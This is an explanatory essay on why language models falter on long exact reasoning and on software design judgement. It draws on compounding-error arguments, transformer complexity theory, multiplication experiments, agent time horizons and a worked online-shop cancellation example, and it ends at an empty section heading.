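# Why language models struggle with long chains of reasoning and with engineering judgement in software

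## What programming asks for, and how a language model writes code

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a short chunk of text or code, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Source code is text, so the method works for both Python and English. The models easily write small pieces of correct code, but many programmers and researchers argue that real software also takes long chains of exact reasoning and judgement about design, and that models fall short on both. Some blame a limit in how the models compute, some think the models only carry out steps unreliably and keep improving, and others think they lack judgement about the program as a whole.

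### How a model produces code

A language model works on numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding tool, describes how software first turns the prompt into tokens, each an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. To produce each token, the model runs the prompt and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

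A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call. This limit, the context window, covers both the input and the output. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google has repositories of more than a billion lines of code, far more than any context window could hold at the time. A person or a program therefore has to choose which parts of a large codebase to give the model.

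*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that information moves up one layer at a time within a pass, so in a model with L layers it travels at most L steps, however long the input is. A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back on the next pass. In written reasoning (also called chain of thought), the model gains depth by writing out intermediate steps before its answer and reading them back as it goes on. Developers train reasoning models to write a lot of this before answering.

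He and colleagues tested the idea on a task that resembles following a row of card shuffles and naming the final order. The hardest version uses 60 possible rearrangements of five objects, so a guess is right one time in sixty. They trained small transformers (the network design behind most language models), typically with four layers, to write down the running result after every step. These models solved rows of every length tested, from 8 steps to 128, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the written steps just before the answer. In a similar experiment on competition mathematics, using open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything, while shuffling whole sentences did not lower it.

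So the content of the steps matters, at least on tasks like these. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers a compatible explanation, that the written steps store intermediate values, much as variables do in a program. This evidence doesn't show how often a model that writes out its steps gets one wrong.

Prediction of text is only the start of the training. For code, developers usually add reinforcement learning: the model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score mostly comes from running the code against tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, identifies functional correctness as the shared basis of rewards for code generation. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) includes a version that fits on one line:

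R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here s is 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails, and w is the test's weight, which is larger for harder tests. The researchers judged how hard each test was by how often three existing models passed it. Suppose a task has three easy tests of weight 1 and one hard test of weight 3. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 3/6, or one half.

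*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes test-based scores as potentially slow, sparse and misleading. In its experiments, a reward from static checking, which inspects code without running it, improved three of four models and cut training time by up to half for some of them.

### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that lets the model read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results over many turns. In Bolin's description of the loop, the model's output is either a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Course slides from UT Austin show one step in which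 the harness runs the project's tests and adds the line "2 failed, 14 passed" to the model's context for the next call.

This lets the model look up facts in the code instead of guessing, and find out when an edit has failed. Combining reasoning with tool calls is fairly recent. In February 2025, the Thoughtworks article *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?* gave the example of a programmer debugging an error about a duplicate e-mail address, who suspects the validation code, reads it, and continues reasoning from there. As far as its author could tell, reasoning models of the time could not call a tool partway through their reasoning. By January 2026, Bolin was describing a loop in which written reasoning and tool calls routinely alternate.

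The prompt grows with every call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one turn. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items. Late in a long job, the model is therefore working from a condensed version of what happened early on.

### One function and everything it touches

Take an online shop in which an order can be new (placed, unpaid), paid, shipped or cancelled. A programmer asks a model for a function that cancels an order and gets this:

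```python
def cancel_order(order):
    if order.status not in ("new", "paid"):
        raise CannotCancel(order)
    refund(order)
    restock(order)
    send_cancellation_email(order)
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

The function is fine on its own, but whether the shop behaves correctly depends on code elsewhere. The refund code has to return exactly what the shop charged, which is nothing for an unpaid order, and do so only once even if the customer clicks twice. Restocking has to undo whatever the stock code did when the order came in. The e-mail has to give the amount actually refunded, and the warehouse has to stop packing the order.

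Real shops restrict when an order can be cancelled. According to *Order Cancel Job Result* (2026), a page of Shopify's documentation for programmers, an order can be cancelled only if it has not been cancelled already and has no pending payment authorisations, no return in progress and no outstanding shipment that it is too late to call off. Shopify automatically returns a payment that is only on hold to the customer, whatever the programmer chose about refunds. The cancellation cannot be undone. These systems record payment, order status and stock separately, which confuses some programmers. In *Orders API*, a thread on the developer forum of the payments company Square, someone reports that refunding a payment through the programming interface leaves the order's status unchanged, and asks how to restore the stock.

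A later change can break one of these links. In the first version of the shop, the stock code takes a lamp off the count when a customer places an order. Abandoned orders tie up lamps, so a few months later somebody changes the stock code to take the lamp off at payment, but leaves `cancel_order` unchanged. With three lamps on the shelf, a customer orders one, never pays, and cancels. `restock` adds one to the count even though no lamp was taken off, so the count becomes four. Four customers can then pay for a lamp when the shop has only three to send.

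Every function here does what its description says. The mistake is an assumption in one function about another. A regression is behaviour that used to work until a later change broke it. The usual defence is to rerun all the old tests after every change, because, as TechTarget's *regression testing* explains, new code easily introduces errors into code that nobody meant to alter. That defence works only if the right test exists. Suppose the shop's only test of cancellation pays for an order, cancels it and checks that the count is back at three. This test passes both before and after the change.

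A test that cancels an unpaid order would catch the fault. To check whether a model has kept the whole chain intact, researchers use hidden tests, which are automatic checks of a program's behaviour that the model never sees while it works. A model that can see the tests can keep editing until they pass, even if none of them covers an unpaid order.

Requests seldom spell out every step, either. Gu and colleagues describe a request for astropy, a Python library for astronomers, to support a new file format. Developers who add a format normally write code both to read it and to save it, but the request left this out. The models tested on this task wrote only the code to read the format. The more steps a job has, the lower the chance that a model gets all of them right, an effect known as compounding error.

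### The same behaviour, built two ways

Two versions of the shop can behave identically and still differ in quality, so how to build it is a separate question from whether it works.

`cancel_order` serves the customer's account page. Four other places can cancel an order too: the phone app, the support desk's screen, the fraud checker and a nightly job that clears out unpaid orders. In one version of the shop all five consult a single table of permitted moves:

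```python
MOVES = {
    "new":       ["paid", "cancelled"],
    "paid":      ["shipped", "cancelled"],
    "shipped":   [],
    "cancelled": [],
}
```

In the other version, each place has its own check and sets the status itself. Some programmers wrote `status in ("new", "paid")`, while whoever wrote the phone app used `status not in ("shipped", "cancelled")`. With four possible states, the two conditions always give the same result, so both versions of the shop pass every test.

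Next year the shop opens a counter where customers can collect their orders. It adds a state, "awaiting pickup", from which orders can't be cancelled. A programmer using the table adds a row for the new state and leaves "cancelled" out of it. If the rule is copied across the code instead, the programmer has to find all five checks and work out how each handles the new state. The phone app's existing check allows cancellation from it, so a customer can cancel while queuing, get a refund and still collect the lamp.

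A coding agent also has trouble finding the copies. A text search for `("new", "paid")` finds some of them but misses the one in the phone app. In *Can AI really code?* (2025), an MIT news article about the work of Gu and colleagues, the senior researcher Armando Solar-Lezama says that standard retrieval techniques are easily fooled by code that does the same thing but looks different.

The preference for the table follows from "don't repeat yourself", a design principle. Design principles are general rules for organising code so that it stays easy to understand and change. According to thoughtbot's *Ruby Science*, each piece of knowledge should have one authoritative place in the system, because copies slowly diverge and a bug fixed in one remains in another.

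Much of design depends on two properties described by Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974). Coupling is how much separate modules (named parts of a program) depend on each other, and cohesion is how closely the parts of one module belong together. Good design keeps coupling low and cohesion high. *Structured design* explains that changes and errors spread along the connections between modules, which is also true of the lamp. If M modules share N pieces of data, there are N × M × (M − 1) of these paths, so three modules with 25 shared variables have 150. By that count, one status field that five places read and set directly creates 20. If the five places go through a single rule, each needs one simple connection to it. Cohesion improves as well, because the phone app's code no longer mixes screen layout with the shop's policy on cancellations.

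Stevens and colleagues warned against merging code just because it looks the same. Their example is a module assembled from a few unrelated instructions that happened to recur across a program. Once one caller needs a small variation, nobody can edit the module without breaking the others. In the shop, customers may change their delivery address while an order is new or paid, so that check reads `status in ("new", "paid")`, just like the cancellation check. The two rules are separate and only happen to coincide this year. If a programmer merges them, a later change to one will wrongly change the other. A programmer has to know something about the shop, beyond what is in the code, to recognize that the rules are separate.

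Keeping rules in one central place also has drawbacks. Sylius, an open-source shop system, takes this approach. Sylius' *State Machine* defines four order states and the moves between them, and Sylius' *Customizing State Machines* shows how a few lines in one configuration file permit a new move, from cancelled back to new. Those lines don't determine what should happen to a refund that has already been sent. Programmers can also attach other code to a move, but the documentation warns that too much code attached to one action may run in unexpected ways.

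The copied version creates technical debt, which is the extra future work caused by a change that meets today's need in a poor way. In *Technical Debt* (2019), Martin Fowler, who has written widely on software design, gives the example of a feature that would take four days in a tidy codebase but takes six in a messy one. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Cleaning up first takes five days, so building one feature would take nine days instead of six, while building three would take 17 instead of 18. The interest falls due only when somebody has to work on that part of the code. Fowler adds that nobody can measure these quantities objectively. Whether the table is worth the trouble depends on how often the shop's rules will change, which is a forecast about a business.

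The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's handbook of software engineering, treats anticipating change as one of the fundamentals of writing software, because most software changes over time. Training by tests gives no credit for anticipating change, so both versions of the shop score 1 under the pass-rate formula. Gu and colleagues made the same complaint in March 2025, noting that correct code of poor quality still often earns a high reward.

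The claim that a model writes correct small code is different from the claim that it builds good software, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. In the MIT article, Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce programming to "the undergrad programming part", in which someone hands over a specification for a little function and the programmer implements it. The classic essays on programming made a similar distinction decades earlier. A handful of tests on `cancel_order` can support the claim about small code. Testing whether a model can keep track of a long chain of facts requires a complete shop program and hidden tests that span payment, stock and e-mail. Design takes longer to test, because its quality shows only when somebody asks for a change such as the pickup counter, and it is measured by how much code has to change and how much of the old behaviour survives.

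## The view that the limit lies in how the models compute

Some researchers think language models fail on long, exact tasks because of the way they produce text, and that more data and bigger models of the same kind won't fix the problem. Its best-known proponents are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist; Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI; the scientist and author Gary Marcus; and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Much of their evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, but their arguments don't depend on those models.

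### Errors that multiply

The argument from compounding error is at its starkest in LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Imagine all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, in which the correct answers are a small set of branches. Every token the model writes has some probability e of leaving those branches. If the model never gets back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

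P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this "without a major redesign".

The formula also applies to larger steps, such as one edit to a program or one line of a proof. The step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model carries out one step of a longer task correctly. With p = 0.99, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it does so 90% of the time, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without error is only 37%. The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half. It is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, which gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. To have an even chance of getting 10,000 steps right, a model would need an error rate of about one in 14,400.

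Dijkstra (1970) applied this calculation to components that people write in *Notes on Structured Programming*. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ, so p has to be very close to 1. Dijkstra's working paper *Structured programming* (August 1969) points out that grouping the components into bigger ones doesn't help, because the groups' probabilities still multiply to pᴺ.

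Dijkstra's remedy was to write programs whose structure makes them easy to verify. A program with ten if-statements in a row has 1,024 routes through it, and following every route from start to finish takes 10,240 steps of reasoning. A programmer who first works out what each if-statement achieves, whichever branch the computer takes, and then reasons about the ten results in order needs only 30. The formula therefore applies to people as well as machines, and anyone who builds something long needs to make errors very rarely or have a good way of finding them.

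Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. LeCun partly agrees, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. When Fridman asked whether the prevalence of truth in the training data might correct an answer that had started to go wrong, LeCun said no. He thinks training can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too numerous for anyone to cover.

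For code, the assumption about repair matters most. Dziri, Lu and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), analysed a version of the formula that allows for it. A model applies the same operation again and again, each time to its own last result. Let ε be the chance that it spoils a correct result, and c the largest chance that a wrong result becomes right again. If the work is correct so far with probability s, then one step later it is correct with a probability of at most

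(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s)

Over a long chain, this bound settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny, since a wrong intermediate number in a multiplication seldom leads back to the right one by luck. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is about 1%. But if something finds and repairs mistakes often enough to raise c to 0.09, the chance of being correct settles at 90%, however long the chain gets.

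Miranda considers the same kind of model. A strict checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, rejects a bad step and lets the model back up and try again. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits the success rates of such systems at different lengths.

The disagreement is then about the size of c, which algebra can't determine and which varies with the kind of mistake. A coding agent that misspells a function's name gets an error message within seconds. An agent that changed when the online shop takes a lamp off its stock count, but forgot to update the cancellation code, would get no error message, because the shop's only test of cancellation would still pass.

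### A fixed number of layers

LeCun's second complaint in the lecture is that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. He took this as a sign that the models' reasoning is primitive, since people spend longer on harder questions.

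Complexity theorists have made this precise by comparing a transformer with a circuit of logic gates that has a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers at once can solve only the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates plus majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on. If the transformer also calculates with a fixed number of digits, it can solve only the problems that such a circuit can solve without majority gates.

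A single pass through a model works well for tasks that split into parts that can be done in parallel, but poorly when each step needs the result of the one before. The standard example of such a sequential task is tracking the order of items through a long series of shuffles. Theorists widely believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* gives a more familiar example, solving systems of linear equations.

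Transformers are strictly more powerful with written reasoning than without it, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied what transformers can solve if the number of steps may grow as a power of the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of the input's length. Most of what programmers call feasible is in that class.

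Li and colleagues found that the fixed-precision transformers they studied gain no computational power from reasoning steps if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. According to Quanta, Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that the benefit begins when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, and that many problems need far more steps.

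Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition with a fixed modulus (as on a clock face), which is easy to split into separate parts. The other three seem to require one step after another: tracking a series of rearrangements, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. On these three, models that didn't write out their steps needed very many layers or failed altogether, while models that wrote them out succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers.

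The negative theorems show that no transformer gets every case right in a single pass, but the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine that a model might handle special cases just fine. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Still, the theory resolves most of LeCun's complaint. Computation per token is constant, but reasoning models can write more tokens for a harder problem, and LeCun himself says that computation grows with the number of tokens. However, a serial problem then requires a minimum chain length, and the model can make a mistake at each written step. Fixed depth therefore matters for a reasoning model mainly because it makes compounding error unavoidable.

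Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that Binghui Peng and colleagues proved in December 2024 that transformers with many layers cannot solve certain complicated tasks built out of smaller ones. Peng says a larger model can solve much harder problems, but it fails again if the problems are scaled up too. A proof like this establishes that some chain of reasoning is too long for a given model, but it doesn't establish whether a shop's cancellation logic is anywhere near that length.

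LeCun remains sceptical of language models. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that a pure language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are no longer pure language models. He adds that a system can run and check programs and mathematical proofs. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a podcast from May, he still calls these models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, though useful as products. His reasons there are mostly about the physical world: the models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and can't plan. In software, that objection matters most where an agent can't test an action beforehand or undo it, as with a customer's refund.

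### Matching instead of method

Dziri and colleagues argued instead that models don't learn the procedure in the first place. They described a calculation as a graph, with a point for each intermediate value and arrows showing which values are used to compute others. To multiply 7 by 49, a schoolchild works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 343. Each of those numbers is a point. The part of the graph that leads up to any one point is a subgraph. Linearizing a graph means writing its points in order as a line of text.

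"Faith and Fate" proposes that language models work by "linearized subgraph matching". On this account, a model has seen many worked fragments in training, recognises one that fits, and reproduces its result. It therefore gets a calculation right when the fragments are familiar and wrong when they aren't, even though the same rules apply.

"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in early 2023, without a calculator. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and, according to Quanta Magazine, two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The paper also used the logic puzzle known as Einstein's riddle, in which clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" determine who lives where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each.

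To test whether the models had just seen too few examples, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, including three digits by three and two by four. It became nearly perfect on those sizes but got only 2% right on four digits by three. Accuracy also collapsed on larger problems when the training included the written working as well as the answers. The team then tried very long training, which sometimes suddenly improves a model's performance on unfamiliar problems. This cost $50,000 for the version without the working and $40,000 for the version with it, and neither showed such an improvement.

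Other findings in *Faith and Fate* support the matching account more directly. Fragments of the problems GPT-3 got right occurred much more often in its training data than fragments of the problems it got wrong. The models also picked up shortcuts, such as working out the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two factors. When the trained model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, which would rarely happen if the model were following the method.

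If models write code this way, they should do well where a shop's software resembles that of the thousands of shops in their training data, and badly on whatever is specific to that shop.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus makes the broader claim that neural networks generalise within the range of data they trained on and tend to break down outside it. He has argued this since 1998, and he wrote the article in response to Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles, which he read as fresh support. He quotes Kambhampati, who says that the models don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm. Kambhampati adds that this needn't rule out using them, and describes reasoning models as learning to approximate how an algorithm unfolds over longer and longer outputs. He has also argued that the written reasoning doesn't always correspond to what the model is doing.

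People make mistakes on long puzzles too, but Marcus doesn't think this excuses the models. He argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious work reliably, and that people usually fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. This is a fair standard for a machine, but failing to meet it matters less for programming than for arithmetic, because a programmer writes the algorithm down and the computer carries it out. Marcus allows that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code, though he considers even that unreliable.

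*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), from the University of Chicago, is the stronger reply to Dziri. Dziri and colleagues had noted that transformers are in principle capable of every task they tested, so fixed depth can't explain the failures. Bai, Pres and colleagues looked for the cause in the training. They trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. After standard training on 80,800 examples, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, though about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It learned the digits at both ends but never learned most of the middle ones, and a twelve-layer model did no better.

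The middle digits of a product are hard because they depend on so many of the digits being multiplied. The fourth digit from the right depends on the sum of four products of digits and the carry from the previous column. That sum is the useful quantity, because its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over to the next column.

Bai and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways. In the first, the training examples initially included the full written working, and the researchers removed a little more of it on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. That model got 100% right with no written working. In the second, they kept the standard examples and added a training signal that penalised the model whenever the running sum couldn't be read off from its internal values. That model reached 99%. The University of Chicago's news article attributes the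 original failure to the lack of an architecture that can store intermediate results, but the models that succeeded had the same two layers as the one that failed and differed in how they were trained.

This result refutes the idea that a transformer can't learn multiplication without writing out the steps. It is weaker evidence against the idea that standard training tends to produce shortcuts, because the standard model did learn shortcuts. The fix also relied on researchers who already knew the method and which quantity to track, and Bai and colleagues say the added signal is specific to this task. In a program for a shop, nobody can say in advance which quantity corresponds to the running sum.

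Dziri's result has held up best on problem length, at least for small models that answer without written reasoning. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, notes that earlier training tricks raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%, but only at that fixed length. Wei laid out the two numbers as a grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and trained a network of 321 parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, the network made no mistakes at any length tested, up to 4,096 binary digits. A small transformer given the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 0% on longer numbers when it had to repeat the step. Wei attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between the task and the model rather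 than to multiplication itself.

Some mismatches are easy to correct. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a transformer to add 20-digit numbers, attaching extra information about position to each digit. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Deriving a program from its specification

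The last argument, about programming itself, comes from *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in Communications of the ACM. The column answers an earlier one by Matt Welsh, who predicted in January 2023 that programming would become obsolete. Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that meets a given specification. Even simple forms of it are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

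One of these forms, which goes back to a 1979 theorem, is the problem of deciding whether any program in a certain very small language has a given type. A type describes what a program takes in and gives back. Theorists generally expect every algorithm for such problems to take exponential time, on the order of 2ⁿ steps for a specification of size n. At n = 100 that is about 10³⁰ steps. According to the column, writing the specification in English doesn't make the general problem any easier, because formal specification languages are in effect parts of English.

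The theorem is sound, but it applies to every algorithm, not just transformers. If it showed that language models can't write correct programs from specifications, it would show the same of any other mechanical method, and human programmers have no known way around it either. Programmers manage because the theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a method that is quick and correct on every possible specification, which businesses don't need. Real specifications tend to describe things that people already know roughly how to build, and a programmer given an intractable one can ask for something else.

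The column's author accepts most of this, and says that existing synthesis tools work by accepting approximate results, using a lot of time or memory, or keeping to a narrow domain. The author denies that chatbots will escape those limits and become a general tool. That is a reasonable claim about guarantees, but we can infer little from it about how often a model will get an ordinary program right.

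The column's remark about English is more convincing. English is ambiguous, so a specification written in it may fit several different programs. The shop's programmer was asked for a function that cancels an order, but the request doesn't determine whether a customer may cancel while queuing at the collection counter. More computation won't extract an answer that isn't in the text. The author therefore thinks the real use of natural language is in conversations where developers and future users work out what the program should do.

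## The view that the limit is unreliable execution, and is receding

The formula LeCun uses against language models also gives grounds for optimism. If a job succeeds only when every step does, a model that makes errors a tenth as often can complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. People who hold this view accept that models fail on long jobs, but think the models often have the knowledge they need and make mistakes applying it. They also think these mistakes are becoming rarer and easier to catch.

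### Deciding the steps and carrying them out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) splits a long task into planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out. The paper's example is an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of every flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. To execute the plan, the agent must look up a fact and combine it with what it has so far, many times over. Even with a perfect plan, it can book the wrong flight because it misread one baggage allowance out of forty.

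This gives another reading of the Apple puzzle study that Marcus took as support. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models in that study followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they must have known it. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles and algorithms, also cites recent work that traces such failures to execution more often than to planning. When Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and all the facts needed to keep a running sum, the models still failed once the sum got long enough.

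Execution errors are harder to tell apart from planning errors in software. When the online shop changed the point at which it deducts a lamp from stock, `cancel_order` had to change too. A model that listed `cancel_order` among the places to fix and then skipped it made an execution error, while one that never identified it made a planning error. Both cause the same bug, but more careful execution would prevent only the execution error.

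### The horizon-length formula

Take a model with step accuracy p, and keep LeCun's assumptions that p never changes and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting H steps right in a row is pᴴ. To find how far it can go with a chance of success s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

pᴴ = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues round H up to a whole number of steps. For a 50% chance of a flawless run, ln(s) is −0.693, which gives the horizons mentioned earlier of 69 steps at a step accuracy of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Requiring a 99% chance shortens these horizons to one step and about ten steps, respectively.

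The table applies the formula to four models, and adds what two different tests would show about each.

| Step accuracy | Expected errors on 1,000 one-step questions | Horizon at s = 0.5 | Chance of finishing a 500-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 5 | 139 steps | 8% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 693 steps | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 6,932 steps | 95% |

On the one-step questions, the first model scores 99.0% and the third 99.9%. The benchmark looks as if it has nothing left to measure, and a few errors in the answer key would hide the difference. On the 500-step job, the first model almost never succeeds and the third usually does. Anyone who tests only long jobs sees repeated failure and then a sudden jump in success, although accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point.

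To double the horizon, a model must halve its error rate, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last: from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how scores on short tests can level off while the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keep growing exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

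This arithmetic doesn't predict that error rates will keep halving. *LEAD* similarly argues that bigger models are more accurate at each step, but their errors still compound.

### Whether step accuracy stays the same

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and in their running-sum experiments, accuracy fell as a run went on. If long tasks also make each step harder, a horizon calculated from short tests will be too long.

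Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a version of the constant-accuracy model for real software tasks, in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its horizon for 80% success would be about a third of that length, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32.

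He withdrew the idea in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on if a parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones. If a model has a 12-hour horizon, a constant rate gives it 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, while Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 gives it 99% only on tasks of under a minute. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99%, the reliability that much useful work needs, are "deeply uncertain".

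The falling failure rate may not reflect what happens within individual tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that some tasks are hard for an agent from start to finish and others are easy. Agents fail the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate falls over time even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Measuring the change within a task requires comparing the same steps in a short task and a long one.

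Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds the next. The 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second open model also did worse on the first half of a longer task. The biggest cause in both was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. The test was artificial and the models were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that accuracy measured on a single function will hold in a large codebase. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

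### Voting the errors away

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that engineers can remove slips. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had managed only five or six disks reliably.

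Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move, and told it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model picks the right move with probability p = 0.999 and a move needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-move solution is almost sure to be right. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, finished the puzzle without an error using the same lead. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs need few extra votes per step.

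Votes help only when the errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues included overlong and badly formatted answers from the million-move run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance. The system discarded such answers, which removed some of these shared errors. One step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the run tested only execution.

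Most programming work doesn't divide into such neat pieces. A Hanoi position can be described in a line or two, but the facts relevant to `cancel_order` are scattered across the payment, stock and e-mail code. The team also counted votes by exact match, which would work poorly for code because two correct versions of a function are rarely identical. Agents therefore catch mistakes more often by running tests than by voting, much as a proof assistant checks the steps of AI-written proofs in mathematics.

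### Forecasters who revised upward

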